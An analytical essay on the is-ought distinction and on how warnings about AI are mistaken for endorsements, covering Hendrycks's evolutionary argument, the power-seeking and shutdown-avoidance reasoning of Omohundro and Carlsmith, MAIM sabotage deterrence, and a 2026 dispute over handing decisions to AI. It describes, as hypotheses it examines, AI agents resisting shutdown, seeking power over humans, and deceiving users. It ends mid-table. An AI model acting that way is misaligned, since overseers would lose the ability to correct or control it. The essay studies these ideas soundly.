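# Why AI Risk Arguments Are Heard as Endorsements of What They Predict

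## What is the difference between predicting, explaining, warning and endorsing?

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) usually contain a forecast, offered as a reason to worry. One such forecast is that competition between companies will push people out of important decisions, and another is that very capable AI systems will try to gain power. Some listeners think the person making the forecast favors the outcome, or is at least excusing those who will bring it about. Biologists met the same reaction in the 1970s when they offered evolutionary explanations of human social behavior. So have the "realists" of international relations, who hold that states compete for power because no authority stands above them.

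A descriptive claim is about how things are, were or will be, not whether that is good. This includes forecasts. Quintelier and Zijlstra (2014), in *How (not) to argue about is/ought inferences in the cognitive sciences*, group statements that predict the world with statements that describe it. Endorsing an outcome means approving of it or recommending that it be brought about. The sentence "Firms that let AI make their decisions will outcompete firms that do not" may be false, but on its face it is purely descriptive, because it compares the two groups of firms only by their success in the market.

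### Hume's gap, and how to close it

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the classic statement of the difference in the last paragraph of Book 3, Part 1, Section 1 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume had noticed that writers on morality begin with ordinary statements about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then switch without notice to sentences joined by "ought" and "ought not". "This change is imperceptible; but is, however, of the last consequence", he wrote, "last" meaning greatest. He argued that an "ought" expresses a new relation, so the writer must explain how it can follow from statements of a different kind. Just before this, Hume claims that someone who examines a willful murder will find motives, passions and thoughts, but will not find the vice until they look inward and notice their own disapproval. One can reject that theory of morals and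 still accept the logical point that no "ought" follows from "is" statements alone, which is now called the is-ought gap.

A two-line argument has the gap in it:

> Firms that let AI make their decisions will outcompete firms that do not.
>
> Therefore, firms ought to let AI make their decisions.

The argument is invalid because the first line could be true and the second false. Adding one more line makes it valid: "If firms that do something will outcompete firms that do not, then firms ought to do it." This is a bridging premise, a value statement that an argument needs to get from "is" to "ought" and that is often left unstated. Quintelier and Zijlstra give an example from psychology. That more intelligent people reason in a certain way does not show that anyone ought to, unless we add that we ought to reason as more intelligent people do. Hume did not rule out such premises, but he wanted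 people who use them to state and defend them.

The same forecast can also support the opposite conclusion. It becomes a reason for regulation if the added premise is "If a practice takes decisions away from people and wins in the market anyway, governments should restrict it." So a listener can't deduce which bridging premise someone holds from the fact that they believe the forecast. People tend to leave out the premises that seem most obvious to them, so the listener has to supply one.

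Quintelier and Zijlstra point out that many inferences are defeasible, meaning that they are reasonable but open to revision, even though they are not logically valid. If a thing looks red, it is reasonable to conclude that it is red, until one learns that a red lamp is shining on it. They use this to defend cognitive scientists who treat facts about how people reason as hints about how people ought to reason. The same point applies to a listener who guesses from a forecast that the speaker approves of what it predicts. That guess may be a good one. Learning more about the speaker might refute it, but Hume's point that "is" does not imply "ought" would not, because the guess is about what the speaker thinks, not about what ought to happen.

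### Two fallacies with confusing names

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore coined the phrase "naturalistic fallacy" in *Principia Ethica* (1903) for the mistake of identifying "good" with some other notion, such as "pleasant". People often use the phrase more broadly, for the jump from "is" to "ought". Moore's main support was the open question argument, which says that someone who understands all the words can grant that a thing is pleasant and still wonder whether it is good, but can't grant that a man is a bachelor and still wonder whether he is unmarried. Moore concluded that "good" does not mean the same as "pleasant" or any other such term.

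Philosophers have long complained about the name "naturalistic fallacy". Ridge, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, observes that Moore brought the same charge against people who define goodness as what God commands, which has nothing to do with nature. It is also not much of a fallacy. A person who argues "drinking beer is pleasant, therefore it is good" is most likely relying on an unstated bridging premise, "Whatever is pleasant is good", which makes the argument valid. On Ridge's account, a follower of Moore could even accept that premise, so long as nobody defends it by saying that goodness simply is pleasantness. Quintelier and Zijlstra attribute a stronger view to Moore, that no bridging premise is ever true, but they require such premises to be true by definition. Ridge's reading is more useful for everyday argument, because people mostly offer bridging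 premises as values they hold and not as definitions.

The historian of science Daston, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy Is Modern*, found that by the 1930s philosophers regularly conflated Moore's point with Hume's. This was odd, since Hume derived moral judgments from feelings and so committed the fallacy by Moore's own standard. The philosopher William Frankena tried to clear up the confusion in 1939, with little effect. PhilPapers' *The Naturalistic Fallacy* still lists three meanings of "naturalistic fallacy": a claim about the definitions of moral words, a claim about what moral properties are, and the inference from "is" to "ought".

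In its popular sense, the one relevant to disputes about AI, the naturalistic fallacy is concluding that something is good because it is natural or common. One of Daston's examples is the late nineteenth-century opponents of higher education for women, who argued that all women's natural vocation was to be wives and mothers. An AI version would be "Firms run by AI are winning the struggle for survival, so they deserve to win." Someone who says only that these firms are winning has not committed the fallacy, though a listener who takes them to mean that the firms deserve to win may have.

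The reverse error is called the moralistic fallacy. Bernard Davis, a bacterial physiologist at Harvard, introduced the term in a short 1978 article in *Nature*, reprinted in *Storm Over Biology* (Davis, 1986). He was responding to the critic George Steiner's suggestion that some truths, such as inherited differences in ability between ethnic groups, might be irreconcilable with justice. Davis replied that closing off a line of inquiry on moral grounds freezes what anyone knows about it, which amounts to deriving an "is" from an "ought". He also complained of "blaming the messenger for the message". The term has since widened, and *The Paradox of Moralistic Fallacy* (Ondráček, 2018) works out a general form in which a person denies a factual claim, and accepts its contrary, because of a value they hold. For example, someone might argue, "It would be intolerable if firms had to give up human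 judgment to survive, so they will not have to." The two errors can reinforce each other. A listener who mistakes a forecast for a recommendation has found a moral reason to reject it, and may never ask whether it is true.

### One sentence, six uses

Philosophers of language separate the content of an utterance from its force, which is the act the speaker performs in making it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. The sentence about firms can be used in at least as many ways.

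| Use | Who might say it, and where | What might come next |
|---|---|---|
| Describe | An economist presenting data on firms that already work this way | "The gap was widest in logistics." |
| Explain | A director, asked why the board stopped setting prices | "We were losing customers to them every month." |
| Predict | A forecaster, asked about the next decade | "I would put it at 70 percent." |
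| Warn | A witness before a legislature | "Unless the rules bind all of them, the careful ones will close." |
| Advise | A consultant to a board | "So start with purchasing." |
| Celebrate | An investor at a product launch | "And good riddance to the committee meeting." |

(The economist can say "will" because the word also marks a general tendency, as in "oil will float on water".)

The words are the same in every row, but the setting, the question being answered and what the speaker then asks for all change. Someone giving a warning usually offers a way to prevent the outcome and assumes the hearers would want to prevent it. The consultant instead takes the client's goal as given, so the advice is a conditional recommendation, one that holds only given a goal or circumstance: if your rivals are doing this and you want to survive, do it too. A consultant can give that advice in good faith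 and still dislike the circumstances that make it good advice. The director's case is less clear because people being questioned about a decision often explain and excuse it at the same time, though the two are different.

A forecaster expresses belief in a prediction, but not necessarily approval of what it describes. To assert something is to present oneself as believing it, which is why, as the encyclopedia's entry notes, "It's snowing, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd. "Firms that let AI make their decisions will outcompete firms that do not, and I dread it" sounds fine. But "I recommend that you let AI make your decisions, and I hope you won't" is very odd, because recommending expresses more than belief. Forecasters often leave off the "I dread it", so listeners have only the context to tell them whether the forecaster approves, and a headline or clipped quotation removes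 that context.

Even "should" and "ought" don't reliably signal endorsement. Quintelier and Zijlstra give the example "the streets ought to be wet because it is raining", which is a prediction. Ondráček shows that "Alexander should visit his parents tomorrow" can propose a plan, state a duty or report what someone expects to happen. "AI should be making most purchasing decisions by 2035" is ambiguous in the same way, and a reader who sees it without context cannot tell whether its author wants that to happen.

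### Words that describe and judge at once

Single words cause a similar difficulty. Calling an act selfish describes it, since the agent has put their own interests ahead of other people's, and normally also condemns it. Philosophers call such concepts thick, in contrast to thin ones like "good" and "wrong", which carry little description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* covers Philippa Foot's 1958 argument that such words bridge Hume's gap between description and judgment. If an act causes offense by indicating lack of respect, Foot argued, then it is rude, and calling it rude already condemns it, so a judgment follows from a description alone. A common reply is that, by the same reasoning, anyone who agrees that something is an overt sexual display would have to condemn it as lewd, yet plenty of people accept the description and refuse the condemnation.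 Philosophers have not settled whether the judgment is part of what the word means or only part of how people commonly use it.

AI risk arguments are full of words that can either describe or praise, and several of them are technical terms that are compliments in everyday speech. In evolutionary theory, the "fit" variant is the one that leaves more copies of itself, but in ordinary speech "fit" means healthy or suitable. "Natural selection favors X" means that X spreads, while a person who favors something prefers it. "Rational" may be the most misleading. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses "instrumentally rational" for an agent that picks whatever option best serves its goals in expectation. This definition allows any goal, so an agent that wants only to fill the solar system with paperclips can be perfectly rational in this sense. "Progress" can mean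 improvement or just movement along some measure, such as test scores.

A few pages can contain description, prediction and judgment. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) first calls recent AI development a period of unprecedented progress. He then predicts that the most successful AI agents will be selfish, a word that suggests blame, and he explicitly calls the trait undesirable. A reader who stopped at the title could think that he approves of natural selection favoring AIs.

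### Three arguments about AI

Under competitive pressure, actors who decline a risky advantage lose ground to those who take it. The argument from competitive pressure is that this will move power from people to AI systems. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, gives a full version with two premises. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because AI systems vary and developers copy the ones that do well. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. In his illustrative story, some companies tell their AI agents "don't break the law" and less responsible ones say "don't get caught breaking the law". The second kind of agent has more options, so it tends to win, and companies that resist handing over decisions "will simply be outcompeted". One careful developer cannot prevent this, because others will build less altruistic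 systems that displace its own. The claim that these companies will be outcompeted is one step in a prediction, and it leaves open whether the result would be good. Hendrycks thinks the result would be catastrophic, and proposes constraints on AI agents, along with institutions that encourage cooperation. Someone who would welcome AI successors could accept both premises without proposing any such measures.

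Power-seeking means acquiring resources, influence or protection from shutdown because these help with almost any goal. The argument is that capable AI agents will seek power whatever their final goals are, much as people with very different plans all find money useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out Joe Carlsmith's version in six steps: (1) by 2070 it will be feasible to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents that merely look attractive to deploy; (4) some agents of the second kind will seek power over humans; (5) this will grow until humanity has lost all power; and (6) that would be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad doubts the forecast. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if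 he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. So even if power would be useful to an agent, it does not follow that the agent will pursue it, let alone by any means. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful, but thinks it may predict little except about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Both disputes are about what AI systems will do, not whether they should seek power, and no step of the argument implies that they should. The value judgment is in the last step, and Thorstad notes that a person can reject that step on value grounds alone, for example by holding that humanity's replacements might be wiser and more numerous.

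An inevitability claim is a statement that an outcome will happen whatever anyone chooses. It is stronger than either of the other two arguments, and people who make those arguments often do not make it. Hendrycks describes his story as "far from certain", and his countermeasures would be pointless if he thought the outcome was inevitable. The sentence about firms is not an inevitability claim either, because it compares two groups of firms and could be true even if a law kept every firm out of the first group. An inevitability claim, too, leaves open whether the outcome is good. Everyone dies, and few people take that as a recommendation. But if no choice can prevent an outcome, advice to prevent it is useless, so people who want nothing changed have used such claims to support their side. In the nineteenth century, Daston writes, conservatives appealed to nature to argue that things are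 as they must be and that attempts at improvement are futile or harmful. Her example is Thomas Malthus, who argued against the reformer William Godwin that even a society founded on benevolence would split again into owners and laborers, by "the inevitable laws of our nature".

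## How have warnings about AI competition and power-seeking been received?

People could mistake any of these forecasts for approval, and published replies to three well-known arguments about AI give some evidence of whether they do. Readers of Hendrycks's evolutionary argument disputed his forecast and treated him as a pessimist. Some critics of the power-seeking argument attributed it to the values of the people who make it, which is a more personal criticism, but they did not accuse those people of wanting AI to take over. Several readers of a 2025 strategy paper about sabotaging rival AI projects correctly took it as a recommendation.

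### Hendrycks's evolutionary argument

Hendrycks released *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched. His first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, even though engineers design AI systems. He relies on three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: members of a population differ (variation), later members tend to resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants spread faster than others (differential fitness). Any population that meets all three evolves by natural selection, with or without genes. Web browsers are an example. Google's Chrome offered features such as tabbed browsing, users switched to it and rivals imitated it, while Internet Explorer became slow and unreliable and died out. Hendrycks argues that AI agents would also meet the conditions, because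 companies will use many different agents, base new ones on old ones, and keep whichever are cheapest, most accurate or hardest to do without.

This shows only that there will be some selection. Hendrycks says how much it matters depends on how fast AI systems change, how many varieties there are and how hard companies and countries compete. He thinks competition has already been winning out over caution. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the field gave up that transparency for the better performance of deep learning.

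The second premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. An agent is "selfish" in this technical sense if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whatever it intends. An animal's information is mostly its genes, so a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder counts as selfish because the queen and siblings it saves share its genes. An AI system that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed has behaved selfishly even if it doesn't know what a human is. Hendrycks also calls AI systems selfish if they help each other but not people.

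Hendrycks examines the mechanisms that sometimes lead animals to cooperate and argues that most of them would not protect us. Reciprocity works only while people have something to offer in return. Kin selection, in which animals help relatives who share their genes, would lead AI systems to favor other AI systems, since humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI.

The technical meaning of "selfish" drew an early objection. When Hendrycks, posting as Dan H, shared a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum titled *AI and Evolution* (2023), the commenter EJT pointed out that behavior can be selfish in the evolutionary sense and kind in the ordinary one, as when parents love their children. If people prefer to keep and copy AI systems that care about human welfare, then caring helps a system spread and so counts as selfish. Natural selection could therefore favor "selfish" AIs without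 favoring nasty ones. EJT granted that an AI might fake concern for people, but thought developers might be able to weed out uncaring systems before they became capable of faking it.

Hendrycks clearly opposes the outcome he predicts, and halfway through the paper he criticizes people who welcome it. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, Google's co-founder Larry Page believes that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber says it is okay that humans will not remain the crown of creation. Hendrycks finds such views, which are versions of successionism, "deeply alarming", and writes that many of these thinkers "seem to be conflating evolution with progress and goodness". This conflation is the naturalistic fallacy in its popular sense, and a careless reader might have attributed it to Hendrycks himself.

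His examples also distinguish success from goodness. He describes Nazism as an idea that spread very well and killed millions of people, including many of the Germans it claimed to serve. He notes in the caption to a diagram of evolution in different domains that the arrow indicates time, not necessarily superiority. He even argues that unchecked evolution would be bad for AI systems, which could get stuck in endless arms races with one another.

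He ends by recommending support for AI safety research. He also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, and against building systems that can suffer or otherwise deserve rights, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which systems spread. Finally, he urges companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to "extinguish competitive pressures". Many people would dispute the advice about rights, but he intends all three recommendations to slow or prevent the process he describes.

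The title is much blunter than the text, replacing "may be a dominant force" with "favors", which outside biology can also mean "approves of". It also covers only part of the argument. Hendrycks does claim that AI systems will outdo people at most tasks and replace them, but he spends more time on competition among AI systems, in which he expects the selfish ones to beat the altruistic ones. Two months later, *Time*'s website published a short version as *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023), a title that clearly does not express approval. The magazine's print edition ran the same essay as *Survival of the Fittest* (Hendrycks, 2023), a phrase that people have often used to justify the success of the winners.

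In the original paper, Hendrycks imagines a war in which leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their AI weapons and a 100 percent chance of losing the war without them. "Rational actors may take this risk", he writes. That sentence would be easy to misuse, because someone who saw it alone might take it as advice. Hendrycks is explaining how competition can push people into a gamble that could kill everyone, and he adds that the AIs would win such a race.

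### What Hendrycks's critics objected to

No published reader appears to have taken the paper as approval of what it predicts, despite its title. The philosopher Maarten Boudry calls the title "ominous" in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) and "disturbing" in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). The closest to a hint of attraction is in Analytics India Magazine's *The Darwinian Tale of AI Ruling The World*, which reports that the thought of machines ruling the world "intrigued" Hendrycks. But that article also opens by presenting the prospect as a catastrophic risk.

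The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Hendrycks in April 2023 on the blog Marginal Revolution, in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* Cowen objected to the forecast and wanted a formal model of the kind that biologists and economists build. He said the model should reflect that people will keep and recommend the AI systems that please them, and that most people do not want ruthless assistants. It should also reflect that people can set up incentives for AI systems as they do for employees, and stop investing in systems that shirk. Cowen also criticized how Hendrycks was warning people, asking how well validated a model should be before a prominent person publicly announces a chance of doom above 80 percent. He ended by offering to talk Hendrycks down to 79 percent, a joke that makes sense only if Hendrycks dreads the outcome.

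Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, made the most detailed criticism. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions (variation, inheritance and different rates of reproduction) but regard these as a bare minimum that many very different processes satisfy. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most Darwinian cases, variations arise blindly, changes are small and offspring inherit only from their parents. AI development differs on each count, because engineers choose changes with some idea of what they will do, sometimes redesign whole systems, and borrow ideas from competitors. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare it to dog breeding. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made most of them friendly. They argue that the ruthlessness we associate with natural selection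 comes from blind selection, whereas AI systems are still under human selection.

Hendrycks had anticipated this objection. He argues that competitive pressure forces companies to choose whatever keeps them in business, whereas breeders can choose what they like. He concludes that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection, even though people make every choice. The main question is then whether competition would lead companies to select for selfish behavior.

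Boudry thinks competition usually would not favor unsafe AI, because customers want safe products. He points out that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, and that the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Hendrycks also uses aviation as an example, but he credits regulators. Deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95 percent in twenty years under the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve new aircraft before they enter service. Either way, the comparison is of limited help with deception, the behavior that worries Hendrycks most. Everyone hears about a plane crash, but customers can't punish deception they never discover, so an AI system that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is.

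Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the result could be very dangerous if superintelligent AI systems ever reproduced and competed without human control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry take up this possibility in *Evolvable AI* (2026). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without such control. They also respond to the example of dogs, arguing that breeders selected for traits that did not affect people's ability to control the animals' reproduction. Developers, they argue, will probably select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might affect that ability to control reproduction a great deal.

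Luc Steels, a co-author of the study, said that AI development will inevitably come to draw on the power of evolution, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*. The outlet still presented the study as a warning. In Quillette, Boudry welcomed the evolutionary approach but thought the dangerous scenario was further off than the paper suggests. In *What Does AI Want?*, he also attacks the precautionary principle, under which a plausible story of catastrophe is reason enough to avoid a technology. He argues that caution about nuclear power led to tens of thousands of deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. This is a disagreement about values and policy, since someone could accept every prediction in a warning and still think the proposed precautions would sacrifice too much.

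In *Engineering and Responsibility*, the computer scientist Bryson (2025) objects to biological metaphors for engineered systems, because people are responsible for what they engineer in a way that they are not responsible for evolution. She does not mention Hendrycks, but her objection applies to some of his sentences and comes closer to the subject of misplaced approval. He writes that unless competition eases, humanity will merely act "on the behalf of evolutionary forces", which may make a company that cuts corners on safety look like a victim of circumstances. Hendrycks evidently thinks companies and governments can choose, since he addresses his recommendations to them. But a reader who accepts his account of the pressures on them may excuse them more than he would want, even without thinking that Hendrycks likes the result.

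### Power-seeking and the charge of projection

The power-seeking argument does not depend on evolution. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro put forward an early version in 2008, based only on the idea that an AI agent has goals and chooses the actions that best achieve them. The AI researcher Stuart Russell summarizes the argument as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." An agent with the goal of fetching coffee will probably fail if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off.

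An agent's goal makes little difference to whether it prefers to keep running. Suppose achieving the goal is worth 1 to the agent and nothing else matters to it. Let p be the probability that the goal is achieved if the agent keeps running, and q the probability if it is switched off. The agent prefers to keep running whenever p > q, whether the goal is coffee or a cure for cancer. Money and influence raise p for many goals, so the agent often has a reason to seek them too. But suppose a designer makes accepting shutdown worth r to the agent. It then prefers to be switched off whenever q + r > p. Omohundro allows for such designs. Boudry and Friederich quote him as saying that AIs will have a strong drive toward self-preservation "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise".

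Omohundro and Carlsmith, whose version of the argument has six steps, both describe a problem for designers, and neither argues that an AI agent ought to protect itself.

Some critics replied that people who expect AI to seek power are projecting. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilization to grow more of them. Chiang wrote that technology companies already behave this way, pursuing growth whatever it does to others, and concluded that when Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence, it imagines unrestrained capitalism. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that stories of AI takeover project an alpha-male psychology onto intelligence, and that being smart is not the same as wanting to dominate.

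In a 2019 article, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the projection is mistaken because humans got their survival instinct from natural selection, and AI systems have no such history. In AI, "intelligence and survival are decoupled", as Boudry quotes LeCun, and intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

These critics question where the belief that AI will seek power comes from. Chiang argues that the people warning about AI are horrified by a machine that does what they do. If he is right, their values have shaped how they expect an intelligent agent to behave, and they may hold those values while hating the outcome they predict. Pinker likewise objects to what people read into intelligence. None of these critics says that the people warning about AI want it to take over, and their criticism should also be kept separate from the claim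 that the belief is false.

The psychological part of the reply is a weak refutation. A ruthless executive may find it easy to believe that an AI would resist shutdown, but that does not affect whether p is greater than q. It does affect how much weight to give the executive's opinion. If many forecasters would have believed a forecast anyway because of how they live, their agreement is poor evidence, and an outsider should look at the argument instead.

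LeCun's reply is about the world rather than the people making the argument, but it mostly answers a different argument from Omohundro's. LeCun denies that AI systems will have an instinct for survival, whereas Omohundro argues that an agent will protect itself only as a means to its goal. LeCun's remark that intelligence can serve any goal is close to Omohundro's starting assumption. The reply does directly address Hendrycks's argument, which is that AI systems will go through natural selection. Boudry warns against the temptation to "project our own Darwinian demons" onto AI, but he agrees that doing so is a mistake only if the systems did not evolve as we did. He says aliens might well be as aggressive as humans, because they would almost certainly be products of natural selection too.

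Critics make a stronger case when they ask what kind of agent the argument assumes. The inequality p > q is decisive only for an agent that cares about a single goal. Most people care about other things too, as Thorstad's bank robbery example showed. Chiang's essay can be read as making this point through social criticism, since the single-minded maximizer resembles a badly run company more than it resembles intelligence in general. Boudry goes further and doubts that talk of AI "goals" is helpful at all. In Quillette, he says that the instrumental argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related. Hendrycks also doubts older versions of the argument. He argues that an AI obsessed with paperclips would do badly in competition with AIs that weren't, and that hoarding power can make an agent less successful at spreading.

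Chiang's criticism of Silicon Valley and the warning about AI could also both be right. The companies he criticizes are building AI. If they train systems to pursue profit and keep the ones that earn the most, those systems may end up behaving like the companies. Hendrycks predicts something similar in a scenario where irresponsible firms tell their AI agents not to get caught breaking the law. The resemblance between the feared AI and its makers would then result from how the AI was trained and selected, not from anyone's imagination, and would support the forecast.

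### Is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction a forecast or a plan?

Hendrycks applied similar reasoning about competition to governments in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). His co-authors were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The three consider what a state would do if a rival were about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might be able to dominate every other country if it kept control of the system, and would endanger them all if it lost control. They argue that other states therefore have a motive to sabotage the project, by hacking it or bombing its data centers, and that fear of sabotage should discourage anyone from trying to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual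 assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares attack because the other could destroy it in return.

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) both for a situation it suggests states are in and for a policy it recommends. Its wording about the situation varies. In the abstract, MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". In the summary, states are "already approaching" such a dynamic, and in the introduction it "could emerge". The summary also calls MAIM a potentially stable regime and lists measures to maintain it, such as agreed steps of escalation, more transparency about data centers, and building them far from cities. One section is headed "MAIM Is the Default Regime" and the next "How to Maintain a MAIM Regime".

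*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, explains competition between states in a way that would be familiar to readers of realists such as John Mearsheimer. With no central authority to protect them, states rely on their own strength. The paper attributes this to "the necessity of safeguarding national interests" and not to a desire for dominance. "Necessity" can both explain and excuse this behavior. But the paper explicitly proposes a strategy with three parts: deterrence, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and strengthening the economy and the military.

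Readers have taken the paper both as a forecast and as a proposal. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) begins by saying that Hendrycks and his co-authors "forecast" that great powers will fear for their survival and will forcibly stop their rivals. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, says that they "propose a deterrence regime" that uses the threat of sabotage to coerce rivals. The paper's own supporters also read it as a recommendation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group and sister organization of the center that Hendrycks directs, promoted the paper's "recommendations" and said that "policymakers must put this strategy into action".

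Most of the published criticism was about whether the scheme would work. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argued that MAD depends on conditions that MAIM lacks, including a red line as clear as a nuclear attack. Other critics included David Abecassis, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, and a group at the research organization RAND led by Iskander Rehman. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered them that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

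| Critic | Objection | Answer from Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| Wildeford and Delaney | The US and China are only months apart, so neither may gain a decisive lead. | A country that fully automated AI research could suddenly leap ahead. |
| Wildeford and Delaney | Sabotage is hard to trace and retaliation is unreliable, unlike in the nuclear case. | MAIM works by disrupting a project before it succeeds, so it needs neither. |
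| Abecassis | AI might improve itself within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. | Most projections say months to years, and states could set earlier red lines. |
| Rehman and colleagues | A state that stops loses its AI program, which is also what sabotage would cost it, so why stop? | Even a state that carries on may choose less risky methods and spend more on protecting itself. |
| Arnold | Rivals cannot see each other's progress well, and sudden advances could catch them off guard. | That is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. |

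None of the objections in the table depends on whether Hendrycks approves of sabotage. The RAND group also raised one that does concern approval, calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that those words fit the state trying to dominate everyone else, and that threatening its project is self-defense. They did not reply that they were only describing what states will do. They wrote that if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival country were designing the next generation without human involvement, "disruption would clearly be warranted". They also want international norms to become more accepting of such disruption. These are value judgments, and the RAND group was entitled to dispute them.

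Hendrycks and Khoja separate the "core observations" behind MAIM from its proposals, and complain that critics mix them up. The observations are that superintelligence would threaten other states, that those states would want to stop it, and that data centers and supply chains are easy to attack. The proposals are meant to make the resulting standoff less dangerous through escalation ladders, negotiated red lines and eventually inspections. On this account, the risk of an attack based on faulty intelligence comes from the race, so it is a mistake to blame MAIM for it.

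Hendrycks and Khoja have a point about the critics who only list the dangers of a race. But a policy of treating sabotage as legitimate could also make sabotage more common, and some of the mistaken attacks would then result from the policy. Estimating how many would require comparing a world that adopts MAIM with one that has the same rivalry but does not adopt it, and neither side has done this in any detail. Their recommendation to threaten sabotage depends on their expectation that states will race and distrust each other. They hope that deterrence will hold for some years until states can agree on a system they can verify. They think sabotage can be justified, but they do not like the race.

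## What was predicted and what was recommended in the 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI?

Hendrycks published both his forecasts and his advice, so anyone could check which was which. Telling them apart was harder in a November 2026 dispute about what employees of the AI company Anthropic believed privately and what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said publicly over two years. Unlike the replies to Hendrycks, this dispute included a news report that presented a forecast as approval.

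### The report and the denial

In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by the news site Axios on November 25, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity "will — and in many cases should — safely hand over authority" to superintelligent AI instead of fighting to keep control. Mills attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. According to her, "Amodei and others" reason that if AI has proved better than any human at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on staying in control. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people ought to use if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. This reasoning assumes that if AI makes some kind of decision better than people do, people should let AI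 make it.

Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described the company's "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Those are the most approving words in the article, but Mills did not identify who wrote them, so it is hard to tell how serious the writer was. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

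The article described executives at rival companies as pushing back. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and by then ran AI at Meta, had written on X three days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier in the month that he wanted people to have agency over the future. He called curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Neither man named Anthropic.

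Amodei replied on X within hours, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He distinguished handing governance to AI, which he called "a terrible idea", from letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish, on which his view was "mixed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He thought such automation was often clearly desirable and would save many lives, though some of it might need to slow down or stop so that people could adapt to losing jobs. A spokesperson told Castro (2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*) that Axios stood by its story.

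The report and the denial could both be accurate. Mills attributed the sentence about "will" and "should" to some employees, while Amodei spoke for himself. He also rejected a stronger claim than most of her article described, which was giving AI "some decision-making power". The claim that this would put humanity on a slippery slope to losing its free will came from critics, but the headline made free will the subject of the whole dispute. Axios's title for social media links referred to an "Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency to AI", which attributed the view to the entire company. Amodei had good reason to object to that. But his post did not address his own earlier remarks, as The Straits Times pointed out, and Mills had listed four of them.

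### Amodei's four remarks

Mills introduced the four remarks as examples of areas where Amodei believes "the best choice will be for humans to step back". This implies that all are recommendations, but only one clearly is.

| Subject | What Amodei said | What kind of statement it is | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical decisions (February 2026) | "We really want to turn it over" | Recommendation, for a limited class of decisions | "We want" expresses a preference that he shares. |
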